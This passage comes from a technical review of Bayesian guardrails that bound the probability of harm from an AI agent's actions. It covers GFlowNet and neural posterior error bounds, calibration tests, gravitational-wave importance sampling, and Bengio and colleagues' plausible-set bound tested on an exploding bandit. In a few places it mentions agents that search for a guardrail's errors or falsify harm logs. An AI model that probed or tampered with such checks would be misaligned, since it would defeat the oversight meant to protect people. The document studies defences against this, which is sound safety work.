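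A sampler may not keep a region that it found during training. Another of their tests used RNA sequences, 8,967 of which count as separate high-reward modes. Adaptive Teacher, which trains a second network to seek out trajectories with high loss, found about 5,400 of these modes during training, but its final sampler produced only about 600 of them in 100,000 draws. The sampler trained with plain trajectory balance produced roughly as many, after finding 3,200 during training.

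Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, point out that a network can lower its average loss on its own trajectories either by correcting errors or by making trajectories with large errors rarer. Standard training avoids the second effect by treating the source of trajectories as fixed during each update. Their method adds the reverse of this effect by raising the probability of any sampled trajectory that is currently too rare. In their benchmarks, it converged faster and explored more than standard trajectory balance, with little extra computation. It still corrects only trajectories that appear in a batch, so a graph with a probability of one in a million may go uncorrected for a long time.

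### Bounds on the error

If the loss is small on every trajectory, the sampler must be accurate. Deleu proves that the learned log-probability of any graph differs from the correct one by at most twice the largest error on any trajectory, where the error is the logarithm inside the loss. If no error exceeds 0.1, every learned probability is correct to within a factor of about 1.22, so a graph with a posterior probability of 60% would be assigned between 49% and 73%. Deleu calls these worst-case bounds "often impractical" for measuring how close a trained model is to its target, since nobody can find the largest error among 10⁶² trajectories.

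Lei and colleagues convert the same condition into total variation distance. If every error is at most *c*, the distance is at most 1 − exp(−2*c*). An error of 0.1 allows a distance of up to 0.18, which is too much for most harm bounds. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 requires *c* to be about 0.005, so *Z* · *F* has to match *R* · *B* to within half a percent on every trajectory. For losses that enforce balance at each step, errors can add up along the trajectory. With up to 46 steps, an error of 0.005 per step guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.37.

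Lei and colleagues also offer a statistical version that doesn't require checking every trajectory. A user draws some trajectories from the sampler and some from the true target, and checks that the errors on all of them are small. With 1,000 draws from each and no error above 0.005, the distance is at most about 0.017, with 95% confidence. But a user who can draw from the true posterior has little need for a GFlowNet. When such draws are unavailable, they use a list of the best objects found so far, so the certificate covers only those objects. In the pump example, if the list omitted "speed → pressure", the certificate for the other two graphs would be excellent even though the sampler was missing 60% of the posterior.

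A high loss is also hard to interpret. Lei and colleagues show that a sampler can be almost exactly right overall and still have an enormous loss on one object that it samples far too rarely. This error has little effect on the posterior predictive but can ruin a bound that takes the worst case over sampled theories, as with the one-in-a-thousand theory in the valve example.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, give a bound that uses the average loss instead of the worst loss but also depends on a coverage factor, *C*. For trajectory balance, their theorem implies that the forward and reverse KL divergences between the sampler and the target add up to at most 2√(*Cℓ*), where *ℓ* is the average training loss. *C* is the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of a trajectory's share of the total mismatch to its share of the training samples.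 Suppose the average loss is 0.0002, as in the pump example. If training covers everything well and *C* is 2, the sum is at most 0.04 and the total variation distance is at most 0.10. In the pump example itself, the missing graph accounts for half of the mismatch but only a millionth of the samples, so *C* is 500,000. The bound is then about 20, which allows any total variation distance. If training never samples the missing graph, *C* is infinite.

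Hu and colleagues also show how the error falls with more training. Under good coverage and some standard assumptions, one part of the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The other part depends on how well the network can represent the correct policy, and more training doesn't remove it.

*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) estimates that reaching a total variation distance of *ε* with probability 1 − *δ* takes on the order of |*S*| · *L* · log(|*S*|/*δ*)/*ε*² trajectories, where |*S*| is the number of states and *L* is the length of the longest trajectory. For causal graphs, every graph is a state. If the unknown constant factor is 1, five variables require about 430 million trajectories for a distance of 0.1 with 95% probability, although a program could list all 29,281 graphs instead.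 Ten variables require close to 10²⁴ trajectories.

These figures are upper limits, and a network that generalizes well from one graph to another may need far fewer trajectories. But the result is optimistic in assuming that training keeps visiting every state with at least some fixed fraction of the average frequency, which rules out mode dropping. Hu and colleagues add that Yu analyzes a different loss from the squared logarithm that most people use. Another of Yu's theorems doesn't involve the number of states and instead makes the required number of trajectories proportional to the largest ratio between a trajectory's target probability and its sampling probability, which is 600,000 in the pump example. As in Hu and colleagues' bound, the requirement depends mainly on whether training reaches the trajectories that matter.

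### Testing a trained sampler

Researchers have often judged GFlowNets by how many high-reward objects they find when a problem is too large for an exact comparison with the target distribution. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) show that this can be misleading. They trained two variants with a flaw that provably leads to the wrong distribution, and both found more high-reward objects than a standard GFlowNet that had learned the target well. The flawed variants also scored 100% on a popular accuracy measure that compares the average reward of the samples with the correct average, while the standard GFlowNet scored between 81% and 97%.

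Their alternative, Flow Consistency in Subgraphs (FCS), takes a small batch of objects and rescales both the learned probabilities and the rewards so that each adds up to one within the batch. This rescaling cancels out the unknown total reward. FCS then measures the total variation distance between the two and averages it over many batches. In tests, the rank correlation between FCS and the true distance was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute.

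The result depends on where the batches come from. In the pump example, a batch with "no arrow" and "speed → pressure" would give a distance of about 0.86 and expose the failure, while a batch with "no arrow" and "pressure → speed" would give zero. If the batches come from the trained sampler, nearly all will be of the second kind. If every possible batch has some chance of appearing, FCS is zero only for a perfect sampler, but in their implementation the batches are the end points of trajectories from a fixed policy. For a guardrail, a better source might be a separate search for graphs that fit the data and predict harm.

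A sampler can also fail because its network cannot represent the right policy. Many graph-building GFlowNets use graph neural networks, which cannot tell certain arrangements apart. Da Silva and colleagues constructed cases in which two actions look identical to such a network but lead to graphs with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The network has to give both actions the same probability, so its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. Giving the network information about the graph each action would produce solved the problem. Deleu's policy for causal graphs is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, so this proof doesn't apply to it.

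They also found that early errors in a trajectory can have a larger effect than later ones, because an early choice affects every object that can follow from it. On two of their four tasks, the early steps dominated the loss at the start of training. To stop any step from dominating, they weighted each one in inverse proportion to the number of objects that could still follow from it, which gives early steps the least weight. This sped up training on those two tasks and made little difference on the other two, one of which was a grid. On Lei and colleagues' grids, however, the same weighting had the largest error of the seven methods.

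Another approach divides the search among several samplers. da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026), in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, report that single GFlowNets often fail even on simple distributions with several modes. They group the objects by some easily computed quantity, such as the number of steps needed to build them, and train one component for each group. Causal graphs, for example, could be grouped by their number of arrows. The components can share a network, so training takes no longer than for a single sampler, and in their tests the mixture converged faster and found more modes. The quantity has to be simple because restricting a sampler to an arbitrary set of objects is NP-complete. Each component has to sample from its own group, but it can still miss part of that group. In the pump example, both graphs with an arrow would fall into the same group, so the split would not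 prevent the failure.

### One dataset or many

Deleu's reward contains the probability of one particular dataset, so the trained network samples from the posterior for that dataset only. Training replaces the search over graphs, and afterwards each new draw with ten variables takes at most 46 steps. A guardrail can use the same thousand sampled graphs to evaluate any number of proposed actions. But when new data arrive, every reward changes and the network is out of date.

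A network that also takes the dataset as input could avoid retraining, because one training run would cover many possible datasets. This would amortize inference in the fuller sense described earlier. Jain and colleagues envisage using such posteriors to choose scientific experiments, where each result changes which experiment is worth doing next. But such a network is harder to train, since it has to learn how the whole posterior shifts with the data. It can also miss a graph for some datasets and not for others, so a successful test on one dataset is weak evidence that the network will work on the next.

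da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita (2024), in *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets*, take an intermediate route. They keep the old sampler, treat its distribution as the new prior, and train an updated sampler using only the new data. This was significantly faster than retraining from scratch on all the data. They prove that the error after an update is at most the error of the update itself plus the error of the old sampler, including any error in its *Z*. The inherited part matters less when the new batch of data is large.

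A dropped graph can therefore stay missing for a long time. In the pump example, the correct posterior makes "speed → pressure" twice as probable as "pressure → speed", but the faulty sampler makes it 750,000 times less probable. After an exact update from that sampler, the new data would have to favor "speed → pressure" by a factor of 750,000 just to make the two graphs equally probable. Da Silva and colleagues suggest starting from an earlier, more accurate sampler if the most recent one is poor, but the engineers would first have to notice that a graph was missing.

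## Learned posteriors in physics, checked and corrected after training

Astronomers who study gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, can compare a neural network's posterior with those from slower samplers they already trust. When two black holes or neutron stars spiral together and merge, detectors such as LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy record a faint signal buried in noise. Astronomers use this signal to infer about 15 parameters, including the two masses, the spins, the distance and the position in the sky. Standard programs use MCMC or a related method called nested sampling, and simulate a new signal for every set of parameters they try. With the most detailed signal models, analyzing a single merger this way would take several months.

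### Training on simulated signals

Neural posterior estimation replaces most of this work with training on simulated pairs, as in the amortized inference described earlier. Here each theory is a set of merger parameters *θ*, and the data *d* are the signal from such a merger plus random detector noise. The network takes *d* as input and outputs a distribution *q*(*θ* | *d*), and its loss is −log *q* at the true parameters. The network usually represents *q* with a normalizing flow, which transforms a simple bell curve into a more complicated shape and tracks how the density changes. The program can therefore draw samples from *q* and calculate the density of each one.

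### Importance weights

That second ability makes a correction possible. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, give each sample from their network, DINGO, an importance weight:

*w* = *p*(*d* | *θ*) *p*(*θ*) / *q*(*θ* | *d*)

The numerator is the probability of the data under those parameters (the likelihood) multiplied by their prior probability. To compute the likelihood, the program subtracts the predicted signal from the data and calculates how probable the remainder would be if it were only noise. The weight is large for parameters the network draws too rarely and small for those it draws too often.

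In the original valve example, the numerator after an alarm is 0.09 for a sound valve and 0.06 for a worn one. Suppose a network reports 90% sound and 10% worn, when the correct posterior is 60% and 40%. Of 1,000 samples, about 900 are sound, each weighted 0.09/0.9, or 0.1, and about 100 are worn, each weighted 0.06/0.1, or 0.6. The weights total about 90 for sound and 60 for worn, which gives the correct 60% and 40%. The estimated probability of a leak rises from 2.9% to the correct 8.6%. The average weight, 0.15, is the overall probability of an alarm, which Bayesians call the evidence.

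Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. The effective sample size measures this loss:

*n*_eff = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

Here *n*_eff is 150²/45 = 500, so the 1,000 weighted samples are about as informative as 500 draws from the correct posterior. The sample efficiency, *n*_eff divided by the number of samples, is 50%.

### Forty-two black-hole mergers

Dax and colleagues analyzed 42 recorded mergers with two signal models, drawing 100,000 samples for each. With one graphics card and 64 processor cores, an event typically took less than an hour with the faster model and about 10 hours with the slower one. Simulating signals for the weights took most of this time, and uncorrected samples were available in under a minute. Two production runs of a standard nested sampler took about a week with the faster model. The median sample efficiency was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the slower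 one, so a typical event had thousands of effective samples.

The correction mattered for some events. For a merger called GW151012, the network's distribution for one mass parameter differed from the MCMC result by 0.053, on a scale where astronomers treat distributions that differ by up to 0.002 as indistinguishable. After weighting, the largest difference for any parameter was 0.0022.

Low efficiency marked the events on which the network struggled:

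| Data | Faster model | Slower model | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW190731_140936 (a success) | 32.6% | 31.0% | |
| GW191204_110529 | 4.2% | 0.3% | Mass near the edge of the training range |
| GW200129_065458 | 0.1% | 0.4% | Detector glitch, and a wobbling orbit that neither model may describe well |
| GW200322_091133 | below 0.05% | 0.1% | Mass near the edge of the training range; possibly just noise |

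In a further test, Dax and colleagues adjusted random noise until a simpler version of the network produced almost the same posterior as it did for GW150914, a real merger. The efficiency was 0.006% on the adjusted noise, compared with 1.48% for the same network on the real signal. The weights showed that the posterior was wrong because they depend on the likelihood, which the attack had not targeted. This is encouraging for guardrails, which may face an agent that searches for their errors.

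A low efficiency can have two causes. If the network's distribution is too broad, many samples get tiny weights, and drawing more samples solves the problem. If it is too narrow somewhere, a few samples get enormous weights, and the estimate jumps whenever one is drawn. On GW200129, the efficiency kept falling as the number of samples grew.

### Neutron stars in one second

Signals from neutron stars last minutes, but DINGO became unreliable on signals longer than about 16 seconds. Dax, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*, solved this by using a rough estimate of one combination of the two masses to predict and remove most of the signal's oscillations. They could then compress the data about a hundredfold. They trained the network on many narrow ranges of that mass combination and gave it the range as an extra input.

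Training used 30 million simulated signals for the current detectors and took five to seven days on one H100 graphics card. Afterwards, inferring all 17 parameters took about one second per event, including computing the weights. The fastest conventional method that keeps full precision needed about two hours, and hybrids of conventional sampling and machine learning needed 21 to 33 minutes. Efficiency was 10.8% and 51.3% on the two detected neutron-star mergers, and its averages on three sets of simulated signals ranged from 36% to 63%.

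Six days of training equals 72 conventional two-hour analyses, ignoring differences in hardware. With only two real mergers to analyze, the network used far more computation than it saved. It was worth training because telescopes have to find a merger's fading light quickly, and in 2017 it took them 11 hours. There is a similar reason to do a guardrail's computation in advance if an action can't wait two hours for approval.

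Covering more situations with one network can also reduce efficiency. Dax and colleagues trained a network to adapt to changing levels of detector noise, and its mean efficiency in one set of tests was 22%, compared with 71% for networks trained on a single noise level.

### How many samples the correction needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL(*p* ‖ *q*)) samples, where *p* is the true posterior and *q* is the network's. A typical draw from *p* lies where *p*/*q* is about exp(KL). The region that holds most of *p* therefore has probability of about exp(−KL) under *q*, so it takes about exp(KL) draws from *q* before one lands there.

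This growth is severe because KL divergence adds up over independent parameters. If a network's error adds 0.5 to the divergence for each parameter, 15 parameters give a divergence of 7.5 and require about 1,800 samples. With 100 parameters, the divergence is 50 and the requirement rises to about 5 × 10²¹ samples.

In theory, the efficiency provides a check on this number. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that the efficiency depends on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance. With unlimited samples, it equals 1/(1 + χ²). *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) is at most 1 + χ², so a true efficiency of 10% means that exp(KL) is at most 10. The value of exp(KL) can be far smaller, because a few huge weights increase χ² much more than the KL divergence.

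But a program can only estimate the efficiency from the samples it has. Suppose the network gives a worn valve a probability of one in a million instead of 40%. A thousand samples would almost certainly all be sound valves, each with a weight of 0.09, so the measured efficiency would be 100% and the corrected probability of a leak would be 1% instead of 8.6%. If a worn valve turned up, its weight would be 60,000 and the efficiency would fall to 0.1%. The KL divergence is 4.85, and exp(4.85) is only about 130, but finding a worn valve takes about a million samples. The exponential rule is accurate only when *p*/*q* is similar across most of the posterior, which isn't true when the network drops a mode.

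Chatterjee and Diaconis show that a common test for convergence, the estimated variance, has the same weakness. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the sampler will probably pass the test, whatever the two distributions are. They propose a better test, based on the largest weight's share of the total, but it also fails in one of their examples, where over half of the target's probability sits on a single point that the sampler rarely draws.

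Dax and colleagues argue that training with the forward KL divergence protects DINGO from missing regions, since the loss would be infinite if *q* were zero anywhere that *p* isn't. But the loss is finite if *q* is merely tiny. If the network gives a probability of one in a million to a region whose true probability is one in a thousand, the divergence rises by only about 0.006. Training could easily leave such an error in place, and the error matters mainly for bounds that are set by the worst sampled theory.

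An independent estimate of the evidence can reveal that a network has missed part of the posterior, which the weights alone cannot show. In the valve example, the faulty network would put the evidence at 0.09 instead of 0.15. Dax and colleagues made this comparison for two mergers, and both times nested sampling gave a slightly higher value, by about one standard deviation. For GW151012, the gap could have meant that DINGO was missing about 14% of the posterior. They then fitted a new network to the nested sampler's output and reweighted its samples, and the resulting log evidence agreed with DINGO's to within 0.01. The check was convincing but took a lot of computation, because it required 50 runs of the slow sampler, each lasting about a day.

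Rare harms need more samples even if the network is perfect. If a small probability must be estimated to within, say, 10% of its own value, the exponent must use the divergence between *q* and the posterior restricted to cases where the event happens. Even with a perfect network, a one-in-a-million harm requires on the order of a million samples. A sampler designed to draw harmful cases more often could need fewer, and the weights would correct for its bias.

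### Coverage tests

Researchers can't calculate a likelihood for many simulators, so they can't use importance weights, but they can still test whether a network is overconfident. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them, and check whether the network's 95% credible region contains the parameters they drew. This region is the smallest set of parameter values that contains 95% of the network's posterior. The share of successes over many repetitions is the expected coverage. If it is below 95%, the network's regions are too small on average.

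Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran this test on seven methods and seven problems, including an epidemic, particle collisions and gravitational waves. Training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every method produced overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. Small training sets made this worse, but large ones didn't always prevent it. The two amortized methods, one of which was neural posterior estimation, tended to produce more conservative posteriors than methods that fit one dataset at a time. Testing them also took about 200 days of processor time per method instead of 2,800, because a trained network can handle thousands of test cases without retraining.

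Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage above that of a typical single network, although some ensembles were still overconfident. Users can also recalibrate a network after training. If its 99% regions contain the true parameter values 95% of the time, they can report those as the 95% regions.

Later work has mostly refined the goal and the tests. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which includes the Hermans study as a chapter, argues that perfect posteriors are unattainable and that researchers should focus on avoiding overconfidence. In science, an overconfident posterior gives a region that is too small and may exclude the truth, while a region that is too large only fails to rule something out. The method has also moved toward routine use, and *BilbyFlow* (2026) offers astronomers a user-friendly version.

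An underconfident posterior is not always safe for a guardrail. If the correct posterior probability of "worn" is 95%, a network that reports 60% puts the chance of a leak at 12.4% instead of 19.1%. Underconfidence helps when the harm bound is the worst case over a credible region, because enlarging the region cannot lower that bound.

### Why these tests concern the average

Simulation-based calibration gives a more detailed picture than coverage at a single level. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure. Suppose the valve's wear is a number rather than a yes-or-no variable:

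1. The program draws a true wear level from the prior and simulates sensor data from it.
2. It draws 99 wear levels from the network's posterior for those data.
3. It counts how many of the 99 are below the true level. This count, the rank, lies between 0 and 99.
4. It repeats the process, for example 2,000 times, and plots how often each rank occurs.

If the posterior is exact, the true level is one more draw from the same distribution as the other 99, so every rank is equally likely and should occur about 20 times. If the network's posteriors are too narrow, the true level often falls outside them, and the plot is high at both ends. If they are too wide, the plot is high in the middle. A slope indicates bias. The program can also rank the chance of a leak under the true level among the chances under the draws. Too many high ranks would show that the network tends to underestimate harm.

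The test needs no exact posterior, but it checks calibration across all simulated datasets together. Talts and colleagues state that it offers no guarantee for any single observation. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated in general only when averaged over the prior.

A network can pass the rank test while ignoring the data. In the two-theory valve example, a network that always reports the prior, 10% worn, is right about the overall share of worn valves and has flat ranks, but after an alarm it gives a 2.9% chance of a leak instead of 8.6%. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that the errors the test can detect depend on which quantity is ranked. Ranking the probability of the observed data under each draw would reveal this network's error, because the data tend to be more probable under the valve's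 true condition than under a random draw from the prior.

Rare failures are harder to catch. Suppose a network is perfect on 999 queries out of 1,000, but its 95% region always misses the truth on the remaining one. Its expected coverage is 94.9%, a shortfall of only 0.1 percentage points. With 5,000 test cases, random error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the shortfall would go unnoticed.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) brings the test closer to the single query by drawing the true parameters from the posterior for the observed data instead of from the prior, so the simulations concentrate on cases that resemble the observed one. One of its three case studies uses an amortized network for a neuroscience model. The result is still an average, though over a much narrower range of cases. Because the true parameters are drawn from the posterior under test, they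 would almost never fall in a region that the network has dropped.

### What physics makes easier

Gravitational-wave astronomers have a simulator based on well-tested physics, at most 17 parameters, and a likelihood they can compute. Few models of the open world would have all three.

Without a trusted simulator, even perfect importance weights would give the exact posterior of a wrong model. This can happen in astronomy too, when a glitch breaks the assumption of regular noise. Sampling efficiency often drops in such cases, but Dax and colleagues describe it only as a useful heuristic for spotting unfamiliar data. The weights can't be computed without a likelihood, so users who lack one have to rely on tests of average performance. With hundreds of parameters instead of 17, the weights can still be computed, but the number of samples needed may be impractical.

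The causal graphs in the previous section are an intermediate case. A program can score any graph, and the ratio *R* · *B*/(*Z* · *F*) is an importance weight. But with ten variables, nobody can trust a slower sampler to have found all the good graphs.

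## A Bayesian guardrail tested on a small bandit problem

A guardrail needs both a posterior over theories, exact or learned, and a rule that turns it into a valid bound on harm and doesn't require knowing which theory is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues prove that several such rules work under stated conditions and test two of them on a simulated slot machine that can explode.

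### What the theorems assume

The theorems require a countable list of theories, meaning that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. The true theory must be on the list and have a prior probability above zero.

If the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

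The list must be countable because a continuous quantity, such as the exact wear of a valve, has too many possible values for all of them to have positive prior probability. Engineers could round the wear to a grid, but the true value would probably fall between the grid points.

### The plausible set

Suppose that after several inspections the chemical plant's engineers have four theories about a valve:

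| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Share of running total | Chance of leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 1% |
| Worn | 0.30 | 0.90 | 33% | 20% |
| Cracked | 0.09 | 0.99 | 9.1% | 60% |
| Seal missing | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1% | 100% |

The posterior predictive probability of a leak is 13%. The paper's main bound is instead the largest probability of harm under any theory in the plausible set, which contains every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the running total. With *α* = 0.2, the set contains "sound" and "worn", and the bound is 20%. With *α* = 0.05, it also contains "cracked", and the bound is 60%. With *α* = 0.005, it contains all four theories, and the bound is 100%.

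Two properties of the set help with computation. If one theory fails the test, every theory ranked below it fails too, so a program that could list theories from most to least probable could stop at the first failure. The set also has at most 1/*α* members because, for example, the tenth theory can't make up more than a tenth of its running total.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

The bound is valid whenever the plausible set contains the true theory. Misleading data can lower the true theory's posterior, so the proof has to limit how far that posterior can fall, which it does by tracking its inverse.

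In the original two-theory valve example, suppose the valve really is worn. The prior for "worn" is 10%, so its inverse is 10. There is a 60% chance that the alarm sounds, which raises the posterior to 40% and lowers the inverse to 2.5. There is a 40% chance that it stays silent, which lowers the posterior to about 4.7% and raises the inverse to 21.25. The expected inverse after the inspection is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 21.25 = 10, the same as before it.

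This is no coincidence. Let *T*(*z*) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation *z*, and let *M*(*z*) be the average over all theories, weighted by the current posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse posterior by *M*(*z*)/*T*(*z*). Since *z* occurs with probability *T*(*z*), the expected multiplier is

Σ *T*(*z*) · *M*(*z*)/*T*(*z*) = Σ *M*(*z*) ≤ 1

where the sums run over the observations that are possible under the true theory. The inverse posterior is therefore a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

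Ville's inequality (1939) says that a nonnegative supermartingale has probability at most *δ* of ever reaching 1/*δ* times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock at a fair price. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying the stock and waiting for the rise. The inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's posterior never falls below *δ* times its prior. For a prior of 10% and *δ* = 5%, the floor is 0.5%.

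The harm bound follows from the floor. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior, the floor is above *α*. The running total is at most 1, so the true theory's share of it is at least its posterior, and the theory passes the test. The largest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is therefore at least the true probability.

A single failure probability *δ* covers every step and every action. If the true theory is in the set, the guardrail doesn't underestimate any action's harm, no matter how long an agent searches for an exception. The data don't have to be independent, so the agent's actions can influence what it observes.

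The guarantee requires a very small *α*. If the true theory in the table had a prior of 10%, a 95% guarantee would need *α* below 0.005, which puts all four theories in the set and makes the bound 100%. The engineers don't know which theory is true, so they have to assume a lower limit on its prior. If the prior halves with each extra bit of a theory's description, a theory with a 100-bit description has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 95% guarantee that covers such theories needs *α* below 4 × 10⁻³², and the set could have up to about 10³¹ members.

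A better proof couldn't raise the floor by much. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives a particular first observation a 5% chance, while its only rival gives it a 100% chance. Suppose also that the two theories make identical predictions from then on. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.0505% and stays there, just above the floor of 0.05% for *δ* = 5%.

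A small *α* also gives some protection against tampering with the records of harm. Suppose one theory describes when leaks happen, another describes when the plant's log records them, and the two agree on everything else. While the log is accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change, and a small enough *α* keeps both in the set. If falsifying the log is a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After one successful falsification, the theory about the log fits the data better than the theory about leaks.

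### Two other bounds

When observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories are identical, the posterior of the true theory converges to 1. Bengio and colleagues use this to prove a simpler bound that needs no *α*. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, any theory with a larger product must assign at least as high a probability to harm.

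In the four-theory table, the products are 0.006, 0.06, 0.054 and 0.01, so the cautious theory is "worn" and the bound is 20%. If the valve is cracked, the true risk is 60%, three times the bound. The theorem guarantees that the bound holds only from some point onward, and the guardrail cannot detect whether it has reached that point.

A third result, which the paper calls the weak bound, also holds for dependent data. It divides the largest product by *δ* times the true theory's prior. With *δ* = 5% and a prior of 10%, the table's largest product of 0.06 gives a bound of 0.06/0.005, or 1,200%. A bound above 100% is uninformative, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer the plausible set.

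### The exploding bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, as on a slot machine, and receives a random reward. This problem has ten arms, each with a known list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both its list and a single hidden list of the same length have a 1, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists is a theory, and the agent starts with equal belief in all of them.

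If a reward exceeds the highest mean reward of any arm, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The best arm therefore has a 50% chance of exploding on every pull. An arm whose mean is one point lower has a 16% chance, and one two points lower has a 2.3% chance. The agent chooses at random but favors arms it expects to give high rewards, so without a guardrail it tends to choose the dangerous ones.

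An episode lasts up to 25 steps, and ends early if the agent dies or the guardrail rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues averaged deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes at several rejection thresholds:

| Guardrail | Number compared with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Harm under the true theory | No deaths at low thresholds, moderately many at 10% |
| Posterior predictive | Average harm over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds; at higher ones, slightly more deaths and somewhat less reward than cheating |
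| Plausible set, *α* near 1 | Largest harm in a tiny set | Rarely rejects an arm; early deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set, middling *α* | Largest harm in a medium set | Similar to the posterior predictive |
| Plausible set, *α* near 0 | Largest harm in a large set | Rejects almost everything; few deaths and little reward |
| Independent-data bound | Harm under the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the plausible set with low *α* |

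Even the cheating guardrail loses many agents at a 10% threshold, because the threshold limits only the risk of each action, and risk accumulates over an episode. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would kill the agent 93% of the time. In this bandit, mean rewards are whole numbers, so the riskiest arm that the cheating guardrail allows has a 2.3% chance of exploding. Pulling that arm 25 times kills the agent in 44% of episodes.

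The independent-data bound prevented deaths better than its theory would justify. Neither of the theorem's conditions holds, because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards and two hidden lists can imply the same rewards for every arm.

### When the guarantee is empty

Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the main theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024*α*. A 95% guarantee requires *α* to be below about 0.00005. The guaranteed probability falls to zero once *α* reaches 1/1,024, so the theorem can't explain why a guardrail with *α* = 0.1 would perform well.

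At the first step of an episode, all 1,024 theories are equally probable. With *α* = 0.1, the plausible set contains ten of them, chosen by the tie-breaking rule, and includes the true theory about 1% of the time. With *α* below 1/1,024, the set contains every theory. For any arm, this includes a theory whose hidden list matches the arm's own, and under that theory no other arm gives a higher reward. Nearly every arm therefore looks dangerous before the agent has pulled any of them. If the guardrail rejects them all, the episode ends before the agent can collect the evidence that would have narrowed the set.

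Evidence also accumulates slowly relative to the length of an episode. If a false theory is off by one point about an arm's mean reward, it takes about 14 pulls of that arm, on average, to cut the false theory's odds relative to the true theory by a factor of 1,000.

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues let an agent pull arms uniformly at random, without rejections or deaths, and compared the plausible-set bound with the true probability of harm. For large *α*, the bound held far more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the safer arms. For the most dangerous arm, whose true risk is always 50%, the bound was usually too low at large *α*.

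The experiment gives little reason to prefer the plausible set to the simple average, since the plausible set at best matched the average. But the conditions favored averaging, because the simulation drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The argument for using the worst case is strongest when the prior is poor and the true theory is in a small minority, and the experiment didn't test that situation.

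The experiment also didn't test approximation. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, Bengio describes the simulations as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. At each step, a program can update all 1,024 posteriors and calculate about 10,000 probabilities of harm, one for each pair of theory and arm. Over 10,000 full episodes, this comes to about 2.6 billion simple calculations, a small job for a desktop computer. With lists of 100 entries instead of ten, the program would have to update about 10³⁰ posteriors at every step.

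### Why the plausible set is harder to approximate than the posterior

On such problems a guardrail would need a learned or sampled posterior. Bengio and colleagues write that approximating the plausible set, by amortization or Monte Carlo, is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone. They don't explain why, but the earlier examples suggest two reasons.

A sample that misses a rare theory, such as the one-in-a-thousand theory in the original valve example, can give an accurate average but not a reliable maximum. If *α* is 0.00005, a theory with a posterior just above that level may belong to the set, and a program that samples theories needs about 60,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The 100-bit theories above would take too many draws for sampling to be practical.

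A small error in the posterior can also change the bound sharply by removing a theory from the set. In the four-theory table, "cracked" makes up 9.1% of its running total, so with *α* = 0.09 it is in the set and the bound is 60%. If an approximate posterior puts "cracked" at 0.088 and "worn" at 0.302, an error of only 0.002 in each, the posterior predictive falls only from 13.0% to 12.9%. But the share of "cracked" falls to 8.9%, so the theory drops out and the bound falls to 20%. A smaller *α* would leave room for such errors but would loosen the bound.

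A program that can score individual theories avoids part of the difficulty, because the test compares each theory only with those ranked above it. This requires ratios of scores, not the total over all theories. If the program misses some highly ranked theories, the running total is too small and the test admits theories that don't belong, which can only raise the bound. Missing the theory that predicts the most harm is more dangerous, because it can make the bound too low.

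### A search that a perfect posterior doesn't remove

The theories in the plausible set, together with all their mixtures, form a credal set whose corners come from individual theories, so the paper's harm bound equals the credal set's upper probability of harm. The Bayesian approach therefore still requires a credal computation, and a perfect posterior doesn't make that computation easy.

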